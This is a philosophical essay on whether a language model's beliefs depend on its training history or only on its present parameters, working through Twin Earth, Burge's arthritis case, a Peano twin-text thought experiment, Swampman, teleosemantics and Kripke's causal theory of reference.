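# Does what a language model believes depend on its training history or only on its present parameters?

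## What it means for attitudes to depend on history

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large collection of text and generates new text with the same patterns. People often describe these programs in psychological terms, saying that a model believes Paris is the capital of France or wants to finish a task. Such descriptions raise an old question from the philosophy of mind, which is whether what someone believes depends only on their present state or also on the past that led to it. Asking this about people requires imaginary cases, because no two people have identical brains. But software can be copied perfectly, and two language models could have exactly the same internal numbers after quite different pasts, which raises the question of whether they would believe the same things.

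We can ask whether a language model's attitudes depend on its past without first settling the dispute over whether it has beliefs at all. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests working with "generalized" attitudes, which play the part of beliefs and goals in explaining behaviour but do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. These states are still about something, so we can ask what makes them about that thing and not another.

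### Parameters and training

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the program handles as numbers. Inside the program sits a neural network, in effect a very long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that the network uses in this arithmetic, and a large model has billions of them. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token,

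$$p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The intermediate results of the arithmetic are the activations. They change with every input, while the parameters normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

A language model's parameters start out with random values, which training then adjusts. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further, with less material and a narrower aim. Developers may train the model on sample conversations or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs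 score them, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. A model's training history includes all of this, as well as the people who wrote the texts and the things they wrote about.

Philosophers distinguish standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them, from active judgments, which the person is making now. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers maps this distinction onto the network, where standing beliefs would lie in the weights and active judgments in the activations. Duplicate models, which have the same architecture and parameters, therefore match on both counts whenever they receive the same input.

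### Stance and content

A belief, desire or intention has a stance, such as believing or hoping, and a content, which is what the attitude is about and what would make it true or satisfied. Someone who believes that it is raining and someone who hopes that it is raining take different stances towards the same content. Both matter in practice. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, and that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

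The past could in principle affect either the kind of attitude or its content. Perhaps a state counts as a goal rather than a prediction partly because of what training rewarded. But most of the philosophical argument is about content, as are the clearest cases. Knowledge is best left out because it depends on the outside world in a way that no one finds controversial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) points out, nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining.

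### Causing a belief and being part of what it is

Everyone agrees that training causes a model's parameters, and that a model trained on different text will usually end up with different parameters and give different answers. The claim that a model's beliefs depend on its training history is only disputed if it means more than this.

The disputed claim is stronger, and two medical examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate it. Radiation can cause cancer, but whether someone has cancer depends on the present state of their body, and the same cells would be just as cancerous if something else had produced them. In contrast, a surgeon could make a mark on the skin that matched a mosquito bite in every detail, and it would still not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito bit anyone. Being a mosquito bite depends constitutively on the past, which means that the past is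 part of what makes the mark a mosquito bite. The question about language models is whether their beliefs depend on training history in this way, or whether training only causes them, as radiation can cause cancer.

A belief depends on history, in the relevant sense, if it could differ when the past is different but the present state is the same. This excludes merely causal influence, in which the past affects the belief only by changing the present state.

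If beliefs did turn out to depend on history as mosquito bites do, they would still be located in the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* warns against confusing what a state depends on with where it is located, using the example of sunburn, which must come from the sun but is on the skin. An engineer could still find the state that carries a model's belief by inspecting its activations, but could not work out the belief's full content from the network alone. Chalmers lists this as a real difficulty for attempts to infer an AI system's attitudes from its computations.

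### Twin Earth

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published its best-known argument in 1975. He describes a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes, which looks and tastes like water, is a different compound, abbreviated as XYZ. The year is 1750, and no chemist on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth, and both say "Water is wet."

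Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O because that is what he and his neighbours have always applied it to. His duplicate has never seen H2O or heard anyone mention it, and the duplicate's word refers to XYZ. So two speakers can match internally and yet refer to different things. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge then extended the point from words to thoughts. We report Oscar's belief with the sentence "water is wet". If that sentence has different truth conditions when Oscar and his duplicate use it, the two men have different beliefs.

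The example has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so a man on a planet without H2O could hardly be an exact duplicate of Oscar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that Putnam's other examples avoid the problem. In one of them, aluminium and molybdenum have switched places and names on Twin Earth, and ordinary speakers on both planets cannot tell them apart.

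### The arthritis patient

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the surrounding community can make the same sort of difference. The argument has three steps.

A patient has many ordinary, true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

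Second, we imagine the patient's life again with the same physical events from birth onwards. He has the same aches and dispositions, and he hears and says the same word forms at the same times. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in his community apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints.

Third, no one around the patient in this second life has a word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, about a broader class of ailments, and that belief may well be true. Burge adds that the argument would still hold if the patient had dropped dead when he first spoke to the doctor. The beliefs already differ at that point, so the argument does not rely on how he would later react to being corrected.

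Tim Crane rejected the third step, replying that the patient has the same dispositions in both lives and so has the same concept in both, namely the broader one. On this reading, the first patient has a true belief about something else, rather than a false belief about arthritis, and picks the wrong English word for it. This implies that a great many people lack the concepts their words express, since few of us could define "arthritis" to a doctor's satisfaction. That seems a serious drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one.

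### Three things that might fix content

The Twin Earth case doesn't show whether what Oscar thinks depends on his past or on his present surroundings, because he and his duplicate differ in both. To separate the two, we can imagine that someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth overnight without telling him. The next morning he looks at a lake of XYZ and thinks "there's water". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Burge holds that a sudden switch like this would not typically change the contents of a person's thoughts at once, and that they change gradually as the person's commitments shift. If so, what Oscar thinks depends at least for a while on his past, and not only on his present surroundings.

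Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw a related distinction for words. A word's history sometimes determines what it refers to, but when speakers defer to living experts, as most of us do with "elm" and "beech", the present community helps determine it.

The content of a language model's beliefs might depend on the model's past, on its present surroundings (including the people who now use it and the language they speak), on its present parameters, or on some combination of these. Externalism covers the first two, so an externalist could still think that training history stops mattering once the model is in use. Donald Davidson, at the other extreme, held that Swampman, an accidental physical copy of a man, has no thoughts at all because he has no past.

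Content is narrow if any two internally identical systems must share it, and wide if it can differ between them. If Putnam and Burge are right, ordinary beliefs about water and arthritis have wide content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts reactions to their examples into three camps: some philosophers think nearly all content is wide, some think the examples fail and all content is narrow, and some think many beliefs have both kinds of content. In a 2009 poll it cites, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, 20% favoured internalism, and 29% gave some other answer.

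### The twin-text case

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is hard to apply to a modern language model because the training text would differ between the two planets. Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a similar case, in which two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, have language but no senses. "Water" refers to H2O for the thinker on Earth and to XYZ for the one on Twin Earth. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why the referents of language models could not vary in the same way, if models can refer at all. But Putnam could set his story before modern chemistry, whereas a present-day model is trained on chemistry textbooks, which would describe water as H2O on Earth and as XYZ on Twin Earth. Different text would generally produce different parameters, so the two models would not be duplicates. Swapping aluminium and molybdenum instead would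 not help, because metallurgists on the two planets would publish different densities and melting points.

Personal names avoid this because two different people can share every fact ever written down about them. The case for outside influence is also strongest for names. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), following the philosopher Saul Kripke, explains that what a speaker refers to by "Paris" is determined by the history of the name rather than by the speaker's own beliefs about Paris.

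Mandelkern and Linzen use the example of Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician known for his axioms of arithmetic. In an invented story about him, Peano's mother gives birth to identical twins, here called Aldo and Bruno, and one dies within the hour. The survivor is Aldo in World A and Bruno in World B, and in both worlds his parents name him Giuseppe. Nobody records the other birth. By an enormous coincidence, the survivor leads the same life and publishes exactly the same text in both worlds, and everyone else writes the same things about him. A century later, the two worlds contain token-for-token identical text.

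In each world a company now trains a language model on that text. Both companies use the same architecture, the same code and the same random seed, which is the number that determines the random starting values and the order of the data. In simplified form, each step of training computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g(\theta_k, b_k),$$

where $b_k$ is the current batch of tokens, $g$ is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The starting values $\theta_0$ are the same in both worlds because the seed is the same. If the parameters agree at step $k$, they also agree at step $k+1$, because the batch and the rule are the same. So they agree at the end, bit for bit. Fine-tuning changes nothing in this argument, provided the sample conversations and scores match as well.

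In practice, the story requires deterministic computation, with the order of every operation fixed in advance. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which is enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge.

Nothing in the formula refers to Aldo or Bruno. Each of them affected the training only through the text, and the text is the same, so any difference between the models cannot lie in their parameters.

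### What each model believes

When asked who Peano was, both models reply, "Peano wrote down axioms for arithmetic." If this reply expresses a belief, do the two models have the same belief?

An externalist will say no, because Model A believes something about Aldo and Model B believes something about Bruno. Each belief is true in its own world, but the two have different truth conditions. Had Aldo died in infancy, as he did in World B, Model A's belief would have been false, because it is about him. The externalist reasons that nothing inside either model picks out one brother rather than the other. If Model A's belief is about a particular man at all, something outside the model has to make it about him, and the obvious candidate is the series of uses that connects the name in the training text to Aldo.

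This answer assumes that language models can take over the referent of a name from the people who wrote their training text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this assumption, arguing that borrowing a referent requires an intention to defer to other speakers. Even if the assumption is true, it may not be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that a model's words may refer, and leave open whether the model itself does. A belief about Aldo belongs to the model and not just to its words, so it plausibly requires the model itself to refer as well.

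An internalist will say that the beliefs are the same, because the two models respond identically to every possible input. They draw the same inferences from "Peano", make the same mistakes, and would revise their answers in the same way on learning something new. Crane's reply to Burge, that thinkers with the same dispositions have the same concepts, applies directly. The models might share something like the belief that the mathematician known around here as "Peano" wrote down axioms for arithmetic, which is true because of Aldo in World A and Bruno in World B. Internalism also fits with the conceptual role view, a prominent account of how language models could mean anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and those relations are the same in both models.

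Some current research on model beliefs also looks for them in present dispositions. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) defines two states as the same belief only if every way of reading out the model's estimate gives matching results, both now and after the model has seen the same further evidence. This standard is demanding. In five of six models, states that matched on a current estimate diverged after the same sixteen observations. Model A and Model B meet the standard perfectly, and would continue to meet it however long they were tested. But an externalist can accept the standard as necessary and deny that it is sufficient. No experiment on the two models will settle this disagreement, because both would give the same results.

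Intuition is not a very reliable guide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2004 survey in which most of the East Asian participants had intuitions about names that conflicted with Kripke's theory. Readers who find it obvious that Model A is thinking about Aldo probably have reason to be a little less confident.

Externalists must also choose whether a model's past or its present surroundings determine what its beliefs are about. If Model A's parameters were copied to World B, people there could ask the model about Peano. Its training text traces back to Aldo, but everyone now talking to it would use the name for Bruno. An externalist who emphasizes the past would say that the model still has beliefs about Aldo, a baby World B has no record of. One who emphasizes present surroundings would say that the beliefs are now about Bruno, even though the parameters haven't changed.

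## Swampman: a duplicate with no history

The twin-text case compares two models with different pasts, but a harsher test removes the past altogether. Philosophers have argued about a human version of that test since the 1980s. Donald Davidson presented his version in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1986 lecture published in 1987 and later included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and seems to recognize Davidson's friends and return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, Davidson's theory of how one could make sense of a stranger's speech from scratch, and nobody can tell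 him from the original.

### From recognizing to thinking

Davidson makes three claims about Swampman, each stronger than the last. The first is that Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, whom he has never met, or remember Davidson's house, where he has never been. Almost anyone can accept this, since a person who seems to remember a house they never saw does not really remember it. The second is that Swampman cannot mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning. Many externalists would agree. Finally, Davidson says he does not see how Swampman can mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

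Davidson gives most of the argument for this last step ten pages later, where he says he can make it without science fiction. In his view, causal interaction between people and parts of the world connects words and thoughts with things. If only seeing the moon leads someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon." People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but all thought and language must rest somewhere on "direct historical connections" of this kind. When Swampman first appears, he has no such connections, so his sounds and brain states are not about anything.

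The moon example doesn't clearly support a requirement about the past, though. Swampman is already disposed to accept "There's the moon" when he sees the moon and not otherwise, but he has no past in which encounters with the moon produced that disposition. Davidson's main reason for appealing to outside causes is that without them nobody could learn a language or work out what another person means. But an interpreter would have about as much evidence of Swampman's meaning as of Davidson's, once Swampman began talking about things in front of them both. Davidson's reasons seem to support a requirement of contact with the world better than a requirement of a long history.

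Davidson might not have resisted this much. In a footnote, he says he is not suggesting that an accidental or artificial object could never think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history that would make sense of saying he is thinking about things in the world. Davidson doesn't say how much time. By the time Swampman has settled into the house and started writing articles, he has presumably been dealing with houses for weeks, so the claim that he has no thoughts is most plausible for his first few moments.

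### Sunburn and "sunnishburn"

Davidson also had to explain how two people could differ in their thoughts without differing in their brains. He compares belief to sunburn, which depends on its cause as well as on the present state of the skin. In the same way, Davidson and Swampman could be in matching brain states, but only Davidson's would be a belief. The two men would still differ physically, in their causal histories.

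He then invents a second condition, "sunnishburn", which is just like sunburn except that the sun may or may not have caused it. A doctor could diagnose sunnishburn, but not sunburn, just by looking at the skin. We could similarly define a kind of narrow belief that both Davidson and Swampman have, though Davidson sees no need for such a notion in explaining how people know their own minds. The comparison shows that dependence on history is a coherent idea, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether our ordinary word "belief" works like "sunburn" or like "sunnishburn".

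### Millikan's double

Ruth Millikan had described a similar case in 1984, in which randomly moving molecules happen to form your exact double. She held that the double would have no ideas, beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes because it had no evolutionary past, a different reason from Davidson's.

Millikan is a leading proponent of teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content through functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan distinguishes evolutionary history from individual history and argues that thought needs both. Her example is a man thinking about his wife. Evolution gave him a brain that can develop thoughts, and his wife's part in his life helped cause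 his disposition to think of her. He also has a certain arrangement of neurons and a disposition to respond to his wife in his present surroundings. Swampman has the same arrangement of neurons and perhaps the same present dispositions, but neither history.

When features that normally occur together occur separately, an argument about which of them matters can be merely verbal. Millikan recalls William James's story of a camping party that walked around a tree while a squirrel kept to the far side of the trunk, always facing them. The question was whether they had gone around the squirrel. They had been north, east, south and west of it but never behind it, and once someone points this out there is nothing left to argue about. Millikan thinks the Swampman dispute is different, because scientists have good reasons for classifying some things together and not others.

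Her argument relies on what she calls real kinds, which are groups whose members are alike for a reason, so we can learn about the rest by examining a few. A student can learn about frogs, for example, by dissecting one. Frogs resemble each other because their genes are copied from earlier frogs and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations, not because they all have the same inner structure, as samples of gold do.

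Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind because they have the same inner constitution, and Davidson and you belong to another, the human species. It doesn't follow that you and Swampman share a real kind. Humans have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and so Swampman probably does too. But this inference works only because Swampman happens to be a copy of a particular human. Chance could equally have produced something slightly different, then something slightly different from that, and so on to elephants and the Eiffel Tower. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not cover Swampman. She adds that without a history of selection nothing in him has a proper function, so thinking is no more his brain's function than making good soup for cannibals is. Nothing then makes his brain's activity correct or incorrect, and she infers that he doesn't think.

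This argument is convincing about the human species and about psychology as the study of that species. It is less convincing about belief, because it depends on beliefs forming a kind in the same way that humans do. If creatures unrelated to us could have beliefs, something other than common descent must make their beliefs and ours alike. Human psychology in Millikan's sense would also exclude every language model, whatever its training, since no model is descended from humans. A teleosemanticist who wants to allow that models can have beliefs would have to look for functions that arise in training.

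### Could present dispositions replace history?

Millikan has a separate argument for individual history. She argues that Swampman's actual responses cannot settle what he is thinking about, even if he would respond to Davidson's wife whenever he saw her. He may never come across anything to do with molybdenum, and he may one day see the wife's sister in the garden, mistake her for the wife and never find out. So if his present dispositions are to make his thoughts be about particular things, we have to consider how he would respond in situations that never arise, and then decide which of those situations count.

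If we include too many conditions, we get absurd results. Swampman would respond in the same way to a perfect lookalike in Australia, and he would fail to respond to the wife in a good enough disguise. He would take Disneyland's mechanical rabbits for real ones. The natural solution is to count only normal conditions, but it is hard to say what these are. A visitor to Disneyland is in normal conditions for a human being. Which conditions are normal for using a particular concept seems to depend on how the person acquired it. Millikan can tell beeches from elms in reasonable light at some distance because her past trained her to, but Swampman has had no training in anything.

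She admits that she is shifting the burden of proof, not proving that no solution exists. The problem is worse for some thoughts than for others. It is hard to see how Swampman could be thinking of Davidson's wife and not her lookalike. It is less obvious that he needs a past to represent the swamp he is standing in as wet. Joseph Levine similarly suggested that one might be able to think of a *watery* substance but not of water, although *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* disputes his argument. The view that Swampman has some general thoughts but none about particular people fits Millikan's examples at least as well as the view that he has no thoughts.

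### The objection that Swampman plainly thinks

Most people who hear the story feel that Swampman has thoughts. If you asked him whether he would rather stay in the swamp or go home, he would consider the question and give a sensible answer. Many philosophers consider the case a straightforward counterexample to any theory on which belief requires a history.

The ethical version of the objection is harder to dismiss. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), David Papineau recalls a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asking him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau, who defends teleosemantics, first thought he could say no because swamp people might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows and pigs are conscious and eat them anyway. On the usual view, killing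 people is worse because they make plans and form relationships, which requires beliefs and desires. Papineau also considers a brain implant that assembles itself by chance overnight and restores a patient's ability to form beliefs. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had the wrong history.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests, however, that the intuition weakens when Swampman's skills badly mismatch his surroundings. We picture him with a house and friends that suit him perfectly, and this fit may be part of why he seems to be thinking about them. If the same body had appeared somewhere with no houses or people, it would be less clear what his thoughts were about.

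### Papineau's comparison with water

Papineau used to say that a good enough theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman, but by 2001 he thought the intuitions were irrelevant. He treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H2O. People pick out water by its everyday role as the clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists find out what fills that role. In the same way, people pick out beliefs by their role in everyday explanations of behaviour, and according to teleosemantics, what actually fills that role is states with a history of selection. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would gladly drink XYZ, an imaginary liquid that fills water's everyday role but has a different chemical makeup, yet nobody thinks this refutes the claim that water is H2O. Papineau argues that merely imaginary swamp people are no more of a threat to teleosemantics.

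This defends teleosemantics as a claim about the actual world, but it doesn't establish that belief depends constitutively on history. Papineau allows that swamp people in an imaginary world might well have beliefs, depending on what the word "belief" refers to. If they do, then actual beliefs have a history of selection, but that history isn't part of what makes them beliefs. If the word instead refers only to states with selection histories, even in imaginary worlds, then Swampman has no beliefs. Papineau regards this as a question about English usage, not an essential part of the theory. Kim, in *Explanation and Modality*, rejects Papineau's claim that Swampman is not even the start of an objection. The story makes it seem possible for a creature with no history to have beliefs. If a theory makes selection part of the nature of belief, its defenders must explain why this seems possible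 when, on their view, it isn't.

The comparison with water has a further problem. Being H2O is a better candidate for what water is than being the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth's surface, because it explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves things as it does. A history of selection doesn't explain a belief's present effects in the same way, since Swampman's brain states have all the same effects without it. Critics have suggested that teleosemanticists should argue instead that selection explains why beliefs can be correct or incorrect. But theories that don't appeal to history can also distinguish true beliefs from false ones, for example by identifying the circumstances in which acting on a belief would satisfy the believer's desires.

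### Kinds that selection holds together

Teleosemanticists' second reply is that the nature of a kind is whatever explains why its members share a cluster of properties. For water, the explanation is molecular structure. But the explanation need not be something inside each member. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop because catching insects in flight favoured these traits in each of them. Representation may be similar. Sophisticated eyes evolved independently in dozens of lineages, and animals' ways of representing the world share many features, such as recognizing an object from different angles and adjusting responses through learning. If common selection pressures explain why these features go together, then selection is the nature of representation, and Swampman only appears to represent the world, just as XYZ only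 appears to be water.

This is a good answer to anyone who insists that the nature of a kind must be internal, but it doesn't settle what to say about Swampman. Selection could explain why the features usually occur together without being necessary in every case, and Swampman has all of them by luck. We could just as well call him a representer with an unusual origin. XYZ also differs internally from water, which is partly why it seems natural to say that it isn't water, whereas Swampman has no internal difference from Davidson.

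We can also ask what history contributes to explanations in psychology, without relying on intuitions about who has beliefs. Suppose one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Each works out how its subject remembers things, finds his way around and tells objects apart. It is hard to think of anything about these abilities that only the first laboratory could explain. A teleosemanticist might reply that the second laboratory is borrowing assumptions from the study of ordinary people, and that these hold for Swampman only by luck. That seems right, but it concerns why researchers would expect their explanations to work, and the explanations would still work.

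### The first creature with a new state

Papineau concedes that if there were many real swamp people, the states that play the role of beliefs would not all have histories of selection, and the theory would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that many real creatures have been in the same position.

A random mutation might give an animal an inner state that no animal has had before, which occurs when a snake is nearby and makes the animal move away. The animal therefore lives longer and has many offspring, which inherit the state and react to snakes exactly as their parent did. Teleosemantics implies that the state can represent snakes in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but represents nothing in the parent, where it has none, even though it does the same thing in both. Peters argues that the problem remains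 even if evolution is gradual and no such sudden change ever took place, because some state must still have been the first to represent anything, however little it differed from its predecessor. Every other type of representation must also have had a first bearer, so these cases are not rare.

Peters's argument succeeds against the reply that only imaginary creatures cause trouble for teleosemantics. As a refutation of teleosemantics, it is weaker than the original Swampman story, because few people have firm intuitions about whether a single new state in a simple animal represents a snake. A teleosemanticist can accept that the state gains its content one generation late. Peters mentions Graham Macdonald's worry that selection could then never have favoured the state *for representing* snakes, since it did not yet represent them. But selection could have favoured the reliable reaction to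 snakes, and the state could count as a representation because of that. A teleosemanticist who gives this answer must admit that gaining content made no difference to what the state did. This is a bigger problem for philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, who combine teleosemantics with the view that conscious experience is a form of representation. On their view, the first animal with the relevant state would not have been conscious but its offspring would have been, even though they all behaved alike. Peters concludes that such theories give consciousness no causal role.

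Training a language model also includes first occurrences of this kind, because an adjustment must produce a useful state before further training can preserve it.

### A language model made by chance

The equivalent of Swampman for language models is a historyless model, whose parameters match those of a trained model by chance. Suppose the trained model has 7 billion parameters and each is a 16-bit number. Together they form a string of 112 billion ones and zeros, which takes up 14 gigabytes. If random physical noise sets each bit, with equal odds of a one or a zero, the probability of matching the trained model exactly is

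$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16 \times 7{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 2^{-112\ \text{billion}} \approx 10^{-33.7\ \text{billion}}.$$

The last step uses $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$. Written as a decimal, the probability would have about 33.7 billion zeros after the decimal point.

Even if only four of the 16 bits in each parameter affected the model's behaviour, the probability of a match in those bits would be about $10^{-8.4\ \text{billion}}$. The bits also need to come from physical noise rather than a typical random number program. A program that starts from a 64-bit seed can generate at most $2^{64}$ different files, and almost certainly none of them would be the model.

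Even so, the model with no history is more clearly possible than Swampman. Millikan reports a biologist's complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their parts collide, because they require long series of reactions in the right order. She wonders, not very seriously, whether a decomposing body could run in reverse to produce Swampman, but points out that he would then be running backwards himself. A string of bits raises no such difficulties, because the noise is exactly as likely to produce the trained model's parameters as any other particular string.

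Whether a model's beliefs constitutively depend on its training history depends on whether a historyless duplicate would have beliefs if it existed, however improbable such a duplicate is. The improbability does matter for other purposes. Anyone who found a file that matched a known model bit for bit should conclude that someone had copied it, so in practice a model's parameters are overwhelming evidence of a training history, but this doesn't show that its beliefs constitutively depend on that history. The improbability also helps Papineau's comparison with water, which only requires that such cases not be common in the actual world.

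If the noise produced a duplicate of Model A from the twin-text case, the duplicate would give the same reply about Peano's axioms. On Davidson's view, this reply would not express a thought about anyone, at least until people had used the model enough to give it a causal history. On Millikan's view, no part of the model would have a function, so it would not be making a mistake if it gave Peano's year of birth as 1859 instead of 1858. An English reader would rightly call the sentence false, but that depends on what the words mean in English. Not all teleosemantic views have this result. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes one on which Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they still make sense as optimized to match the world. An internalist would say that the duplicate has whatever beliefs Model A has.

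Our intuitions are probably less help here than they are with Swampman. It is hard to deny that Swampman thinks, partly because he seems to be a person whom it would be wrong to kill, and fewer people feel that way about a file. Still, as with Swampman, anyone who says that the trained model has beliefs needs to explain why an exact duplicate would lack them.

A historical theory of belief also faces a difficulty with software that does not arise for people. Davidson and Swampman are two separate bodies, but the trained model and its duplicate have the same parameters. If a model is just its architecture and parameters, the two are one model, which cannot both have beliefs and lack them. So anyone who thinks belief requires a history must attribute beliefs to particular copies of a model, each with its own origin, and not to the model in the abstract.

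## How a model's words could inherit reference from its training text

A language model's training text is full of names that people used to refer to particular people and places. If a model's training history gives its beliefs their content, it might do so through those names. This idea starts from Saul Kripke's account, in *Naming and Necessity*, of how names work when people use them.

Kripke was arguing against the view, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers through a description. On this view, a speaker connects "Barack Obama" with a body of information, and the name refers to whoever fits it. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, illustrates Kripke's objection with Martha, who has never heard of Obama until a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. When Martha repeats this or asks who Obama is, she is talking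 about Obama. But everything she has heard about him is false, so her information can't be what picks him out. A defender of descriptions could say that she still has one, such as "the man that person was talking about". But that description only works because of how the other person used the name, which is close to Kripke's own answer.

On Kripke's account, someone first attaches a name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it, as parents do when they name a baby. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. A man who has only heard that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, and could not tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because a chain of communication links him to Feynman. Kripke adds that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon"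 and gives it to a pet aardvark has not continued the old chain. Kripke thought that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", work in much the same way, except that people first attach them to samples.

### Ants, Luke and the training text

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this account to language models by comparing two cases. At a picnic, ants crossing the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke texts you the same sentence, which he has just read in a short article and which is all he knows about Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, while the ants haven't said anything. Luke could no more recognize Peano than the ants could, so Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to his membership in a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.

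This answers a common argument against language models, that they receive only strings of symbols and the form of a symbol does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form does not determine reference, but deny that models receive only form. People used the strings in the training text to refer to things, and this history can fix what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to the history of his word "Peano" either, and wrongly thinks that it goes back to the man who proved incompleteness.

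They leave open whether a model belongs to our speech community, and so whether its words refer. But one of their cases makes membership look easy to acquire. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano.

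Neither comparison settles whether a model's words refer. Izzy is a human who wants things and means what he writes, so his case shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference, but not that a language model belongs to any linguistic community. Luke, unlike the ants, is connected to a chain of earlier uses of a name and intends to use that name. A model trained on human text has at least a causal connection to the earlier uses but may have no intentions, so we need to know which of the two explains why Luke refers and the ants don't.

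### The missing intention

*Naming and Necessity* seems to favour the view that reference depends partly on the speaker's intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* supports this view with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Most of us would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. If so, what she said depends partly on her intention, and a system with no intentions would say nothing in particular.

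Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention could be very slight. A child can use names successfully without being able to say anything coherent about reference, so an implicit intention to go along with other speakers must be enough. They don't claim that models have this intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies that they do, partly because a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the network's first step. Later layers replace each word's starting vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, so "bank" gets different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about money. Separating the two senses doesn't amount to meaning one of them, but the model does have the information that Sita's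 intention would need.

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and asks what the intention Kripke requires is for. People mostly use familiar names without intending anything about reference, and the names still refer. After someone has learned a name, it seems to be enough that they don't intend to use it in a new way, and a system without intentions meets that condition trivially. Learning the name requires more, because something has to connect the learner's future uses with other people's earlier ones. An intention to use the name as others do can make this connection in people, and according to Koch, training makes it in a language model, because developers build models to apply words as the training text does. Kripke wanted to rule out cases like the aardvark, and we can also rule them out by building a system that doesn't produce them.

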